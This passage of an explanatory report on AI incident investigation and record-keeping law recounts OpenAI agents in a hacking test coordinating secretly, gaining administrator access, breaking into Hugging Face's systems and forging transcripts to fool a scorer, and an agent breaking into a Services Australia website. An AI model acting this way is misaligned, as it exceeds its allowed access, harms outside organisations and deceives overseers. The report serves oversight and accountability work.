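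The onset is harder to date, because it depends on which behaviour counts as the start. According to OpenAI, an agent first left an unexpected file in an internal software store on 20 April, and an agent first sent a message to others on 12 May. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. An alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the store. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. An investigator who dated the onset from the intrusion would have missed nearly three months of signs.

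Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both independent research organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' conduct. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), relies mainly on two records. One is a copy of the message board that the agents had improvised, with more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The other is a set of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

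OpenAI first supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection cannot show what share of agents took part, because it tends to leave out those that did not. The investigators pointed out the gap, and OpenAI added transcripts from agents that had used the board, whether or not they had joined the attack. About 700 agents had joined. Of the 533 already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

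Wijk and colleagues also tested whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so they estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

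#### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues think that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents wanted solutions from Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, however, the agents had found a way to calculate the correct answers themselves. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated answers and passed.

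This explanation fits the agents' conduct better, since they had little reason to steal answers they could already calculate. One of the main coordinators also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and lost interest when other agents found no connection. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

The agents' choice of tasks is evidence that does not depend on their written reasoning. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with a task they could not solve were evidently much more likely to look for another way to pass.

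#### What stayed uncertain

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified the record of a command or its result. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to edit or delete messages. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the board much, but they could not rule it out.

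The outside investigators also had very little from before July. OpenAI says it preserved the compromised software store's storage on 5 July, but the replacement started empty, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch. They could not explain why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important without explanation. According to The Decoder, METR had already called for companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the findings.

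The biggest gap in the investigation was that investigators could not rerun the model behind about 95% of the agents under different conditions, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. OpenAI did test how often a model attacked systems outside its task, and the rate could be over 100 times lower with the instructions and agent software from one of its products. The experiment changed both together, so it does not show whether the instructions, the software or both lowered the rate. The report names the product as ChatGPT in one passage and as Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in another.

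### The Services Australia case

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its records of past tests and training for similar behaviour. It found that one of its agents, asked to research public spending on medicine, had broken into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. As in the Hugging Face incident, the agent was OpenAI's own and no outsider had altered it.

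| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Canberra) | The agent enters the website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness in the website | 88 |

The later dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises. The documents also show that the agent broke in between about 4 and 5 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in London and California, which is why some accounts give 18 June and others 19 June. Investigators who combine logs from several countries need to convert all timestamps to the same time zone, or they may put events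 in the wrong order.

OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the incident and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed a mailbox for public tip-offs, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

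The government's own systems had not detected the break-in. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why (*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). OpenAI could find the break-in only because it had kept the records of its agents' runs. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the break-in might never have been discovered. The agency began to investigate after almost three months, so if it had kept its server logs for only two, it would have had none from the time of the break-in.

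OpenAI says the agent read internal files and settings and created a small test file. The company says it found no evidence of access to patient records. Services Australia confirmed the weakness, which shows how the agent could have got in. Investigators need the agency's logs or OpenAI's to establish what the agent did inside.

Later documents cast doubt on one early assurance. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that in September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agents' contacts with three other public websites appeared "entirely normal". One of these sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to the timeline from November, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute just before it turned to Medicare. That attempt was not normal, even if the agent obtained only public information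 there.

### A model's own account as evidence

Asking an AI system why it did something is the simplest way to investigate it, but the answer is weak evidence. A model asked in a new session has no memory of the earlier one, and even in the same session it writes new text to fit the conversation so far. It may produce a plausible reason that had no influence on what it did. For example, when users asked Grok for the instruction behind its off-topic remarks in May 2025, it gave a text that it may have made up. In the invented case, the pharmacy's investigator could ask the chatbot whether anyone had told it to recommend the remedy, but she would still need the copy of the server's memory to know what the prompt contained.

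Reasoning that a model wrote before it acted is better evidence, but it can be incomplete. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. An investigator relying on this reasoning would usually have missed the real cause. Reasoning can also include things that make little difference, as Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 with models' remarks about being tested.

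The agents in the Hugging Face incident were much more open. At least 20% of them wrote that they were interested in altering their transcripts, and some explained how they would fake a record. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, so the agents had not learned to worry about a scorer reading it. Penalising such remarks in training might teach models to leave them out.

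These admissions are convincing mainly because other records support them. In one transcript, an agent ran a command that should have printed one word, but the record showed a different one, and the agent then wrote that the fake had worked. The claim that the agents were trying to fool only the automatic scorer, not people, is harder to support. It relies largely on the agents never mentioning that they meant to deceive people, and the hint experiment shows how much written reasoning can omit.

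Written reasoning can still be useful as a warning. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded that system after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so this is not a fair test of whether it would catch the next incident.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read them, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation, and they tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, but the AI summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.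 A second AI reviewer said the summary might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

The investigators saw no sign that the AI readers had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed if the readers had. Using a model from another developer would reduce the risk of shared bias, and people should read the original passages behind every important conclusion. If an agent's reasoning points to a cause, the investigator should also rerun the task without that cause. For instance, OpenAI could have rerun the task in a simulation, told the agents that no scorer would read their transcripts, and checked whether they still tried to break into Hugging Face's systems.

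## Why records matter for accountability and what the law requires

When an AI system harms someone, who is held responsible depends largely on records. Suppose a customer of the pharmacy chain in the invented case took the herbal remedy with her blood thinners, ended up in hospital and sued. She would have to show what the chatbot told her, and probably also what the company knew and whose fault the advice was. The company would hold most of this evidence.

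The company could no longer match many of the chatbot's recommendations to customers, so some customers would have to rely on memory or a screenshot. A customer with neither could show only that she had asked about sleep while the altered prompt was in use. That would probably not be enough, because civil courts usually require a claimant to show that her account is more likely true than not, and the altered chatbot recommended the remedy in only about 23% of its answers to such questions.

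The dates would affect what a customer could prove about the company's knowledge. Someone altered the prompt on 28 May. From 1 June, the company's own test answers contained the recommendation, although nobody scored them for it until 9 June. A customer who got the recommendation on 29 May could not say that the company had missed a warning, but one who got it on 3 June could argue that the company should have noticed two days earlier. She would have had no basis for that argument if the company had kept only its scores for referrals to a pharmacist, which hardly changed.

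Records can also protect a company. The pharmacy can point to the approved prompt and the lack of any approval for the extra sentence. Without these records, it would struggle to show that the sentence was not its own marketing idea. The approved system never recommended the remedy in tests, which largely clears the model's developer. The transcript would show whether the customer had mentioned her medicine. The intruder is to blame for the edit, but the company may share the fault because it left a former contractor's account open.

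Tests of commercial endpoints suggest that some providers change their models without saying so. A company that rents a closed model may then be blamed for changes in its answers that it did not cause. Its best defence is a set of dated answers to the same reference prompts, together with proof that its own prompt and documents stayed the same.

Regulators have the same difficulty in proving what a provider knew. Before the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was released, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that it was slightly off, but the public knows this only because OpenAI disclosed it. Companies have a reason to keep fewer records, because a note showing that staff noticed a fault and waited is strong evidence for a claimant. The law can respond by requiring records or by holding their absence against the defendant. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software placed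 on the market after 9 December 2026, takes the second approach. If a court orders a company to disclose relevant evidence and the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act directly requires records, mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release. For most systems, the article does not list what each entry should contain. It never mentions the model version or the system prompt, so a provider could keep logs with little information about which version made a decision.

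Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws can change this period. If a rejected job applicant learns a year later that the software may have been biased, the record of her application could already be gone. She might still find out how the system worked in general, because providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

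Article 72 comes closest to requiring providers to look for drift. They must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The article sets no test, frequency or threshold.

Under Article 73, providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must also investigate. Until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Reinstalling the approved version before then could break this rule.

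Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An unexplained change in a system's behaviour that does none of these is not a serious incident. But if an update makes recruitment software discriminate against women, the provider may have to report it even if nobody is physically hurt.

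A "substantial modification" is a change after release that the provider did not plan in its original conformity assessment, the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. It requires a new assessment, and a deployer that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties. Suppose a recruitment company's software uses a rented model, and the model's developer replaces it with one that ranks older applicants lower. The company did not plan this, and its software may no longer comply, so the change probably qualifies. The company would need results from before and after the replacement to know that the rankings had changed. The definition sets no numerical limit, so the provider makes the first judgement about whether a change qualifies.

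The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed most of these duties. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade federation, reports that the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone software and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products.

| Duty | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
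| Automatic logs, kept for at least six months (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Providers; deployers must also keep logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Unclear; probably little effect before the dates above |
| New assessment after a substantial modification | Whoever counts as the provider after the change | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
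| Incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | Developers of those models | 2 August 2025 |

It is unclear when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply, because they are in a different chapter from the other duties. The *Article 73* page of the unofficial guide artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026. But the incident duty covers only high-risk systems, so it can have little effect until the rules for those systems apply. Records will matter for older systems too, because most systems already on the market by the new dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly.

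#### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must keep technical documentation up to date. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the developer to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains how developers can comply.

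act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five-day deadline covers the theft of a model's weights, and presumably also covers an intruder altering them.

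The Code also requires developers to update their report on a model's risks when something seriously undermines the report's conclusions. If the cause is a deliberate change, such as further training, they must finish the update before releasing the changed model. The requirement applies only to changes that affect severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, so a drop in a model's accuracy at bookkeeping would not require an update.

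### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have laws for developers of "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws would not cover the pharmacy chain or the resellers unless they trained such a model themselves.

The texts of all three laws, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. It is any of four events:

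1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

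An unexplained change in behaviour that harms nobody is therefore reportable only if it involves this kind of deception. Neither the flattering version of GPT-4o nor Grok's edited prompts would have been reportable. If an intruder secretly retrained a frontier model and the developer caught the change before anyone was hurt, none of the three laws would require a report. The first event also covers only weights, not system prompts.

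The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions. The exception for tests of deception might not apply, because the test they were taking measured hacking. But OpenAI could argue that the agents meant to fool only an automatic scorer, or that such small falsifications did not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
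|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it occurred |
| If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
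| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the California and New York penalties, and a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, gives the starting date and penalties for Illinois.

In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins when a developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred, which leaves less time for long internal checks like those that preceded OpenAI's email to Services Australia. But a developer that tests rarely and deletes its logs early may never learn enough for the period to begin.

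The laws require developers to publish a report with each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, but each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. No law requires a comparison with the previous version, so a developer could comply without mentioning that its model now refuses fewer requests or flatters more users.

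These laws offer little help to someone who wants to sue. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised totals. New York's act creates no private right to sue, although it leaves existing rights alone. It also allows a large developer to argue that another person or factor caused the harm, which an injured person would find hard to rebut without the developer's logs. New York's new oversight office may close some of these gaps, because it can consider further reporting requirements, including for information gathered after an incident.

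### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Normally, a significant change to an authorised device needs fresh permission, which is awkward for software that improves with new data. Congress provided an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. According to the agency's 2024 guidance for AI, a plan has three parts:

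1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol that explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, including the results a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

An invented example is software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The authorised version finds 92% of strokes. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on scans from new hospitals, as long as each new version finds at least 91% of strokes overall and at least 88% on every brand of scanner. If a new version finds 93% overall but only 84% on one brand, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan, even though the overall rate has improved. The manufacturer would also need new permission to make the software look for tumours, because that changes the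 device's purpose.

The plan makes it easier to judge an update afterwards, because an investigator can compare the released version and its test results with what the FDA approved. The manufacturer cannot choose a more convenient standard after something goes wrong. The EU's definition of substantial modification allows something similar, since it excludes changes that the provider planned in its original assessment.

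This approach suits a device with one purpose and clear correct answers. It would be much harder to apply to a general chatbot, whose developer cannot list every behaviour that an update might affect. Usama and Qadir's similar scheme did not work for open-ended chat. The approach also requires the manufacturer to control the whole system. If the stroke software used a rented model under a name that always points to the newest version, the model's developer could change the device without following the plan.

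### What organisations still lack

Many organisations may not be ready for the monitoring these laws call for. NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues for the US standards agency, found that practitioners lacked agreed standards for monitoring and often did not know what to measure. Workshop participants questioned whether anyone had established baselines, and asked for thresholds that would trigger a review. Correct answers to test against were often late, expensive or unavailable.

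Participants said it was unclear what the plan was when a monitor found an anomaly, and who was responsible for fixing the problem. Those who wanted to report odd model behaviour, rather than an ordinary security flaw, did not know where to send the report. Public incident databases each use their own criteria, which makes it hard to combine their records or count how often a given type of incident happens.

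Participants also described commercial obstacles, including pressure to release products quickly and a lack of incentives to report incidents. One asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance after so many failures. The evidence comes from workshop notes and a literature review that ended in June 2025, so it shows what practitioners found difficult but not how many companies have each problem.

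### The dispute over public change logs

A public change log would give the date of every change to a deployed system, the layer it affected, the reason for it and its measured effect. Customers could then check whether a sudden drop in quality coincided with an update. Researchers could also check their test results against the log, as B3IT's developers did for one change using Together AI's public log.

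A company can omit or misreport changes in its own log, so the log works best alongside independent monitoring. If an outside test detects a change that is missing from the log, a regulator can ask the company about that change. The log can also show that an otherwise suspicious alarm had an ordinary cause, such as a move to new hardware.

Companies object that a detailed log would reveal trade secrets, a concern Rao and colleagues cite along with the fear that disclosure could expose a company to lawsuits. The trade-secret objection has some merit for routing rules and training methods, which competitors could copy, but is much weaker for the date of a change and the layer it affected. A company can report that new weights reduced refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 4% without explaining how it trained the model.

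Security is a better reason to withhold details. An entry describing a disguise that a filter no longer recognises would show attackers what to try. But the company could publish the date immediately and the details once it has fixed the weakness, as software companies often do with security flaws. Similarly, the three state laws let developers redact the documents they require to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the full text for five years, so the redacted passages would still exist if a court later asked for them.

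Monitoring one endpoint with hourly checks is cheap, but an investigation like the one after the Hugging Face incident is expensive. Participants in the NIST workshops also worried about the cost of human reviewers and the shortage of qualified staff. A small company could reasonably keep a simple log and reserve more expensive tests for systems that can do serious harm.

Privacy is a strong objection to publishing conversations, but a change log doesn't need to include them. Investigators sometimes need to see conversations, but Rao and colleagues note that logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also block sharing.

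Confidential disclosure to an auditor answers many of these objections. The Illinois law gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. To protect secrets, the developer can require auditors to work on its premises without copying anything or taking notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither California nor New York has such a requirement.

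Confidential audits also have weaknesses. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor may be reluctant to lose a client. A ban on taking notes could make a complicated log hard to check. Auditors also depend heavily on access. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed. The Illinois audit checks whether a developer follows the law's safety and transparency rules, so an auditor could approve a company whose chatbot had become much less reliable.

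Yearly audits could also miss a fault that begins and ends between them, as Anthropic's serving bugs did in 2025. Outside testers could check for such faults every day, but most of the providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample restrict benchmarking. Lawmakers could require providers to allow honest testing. Such testing would reveal no trade secrets and cost providers little, because the testers would pay for a service already on sale.
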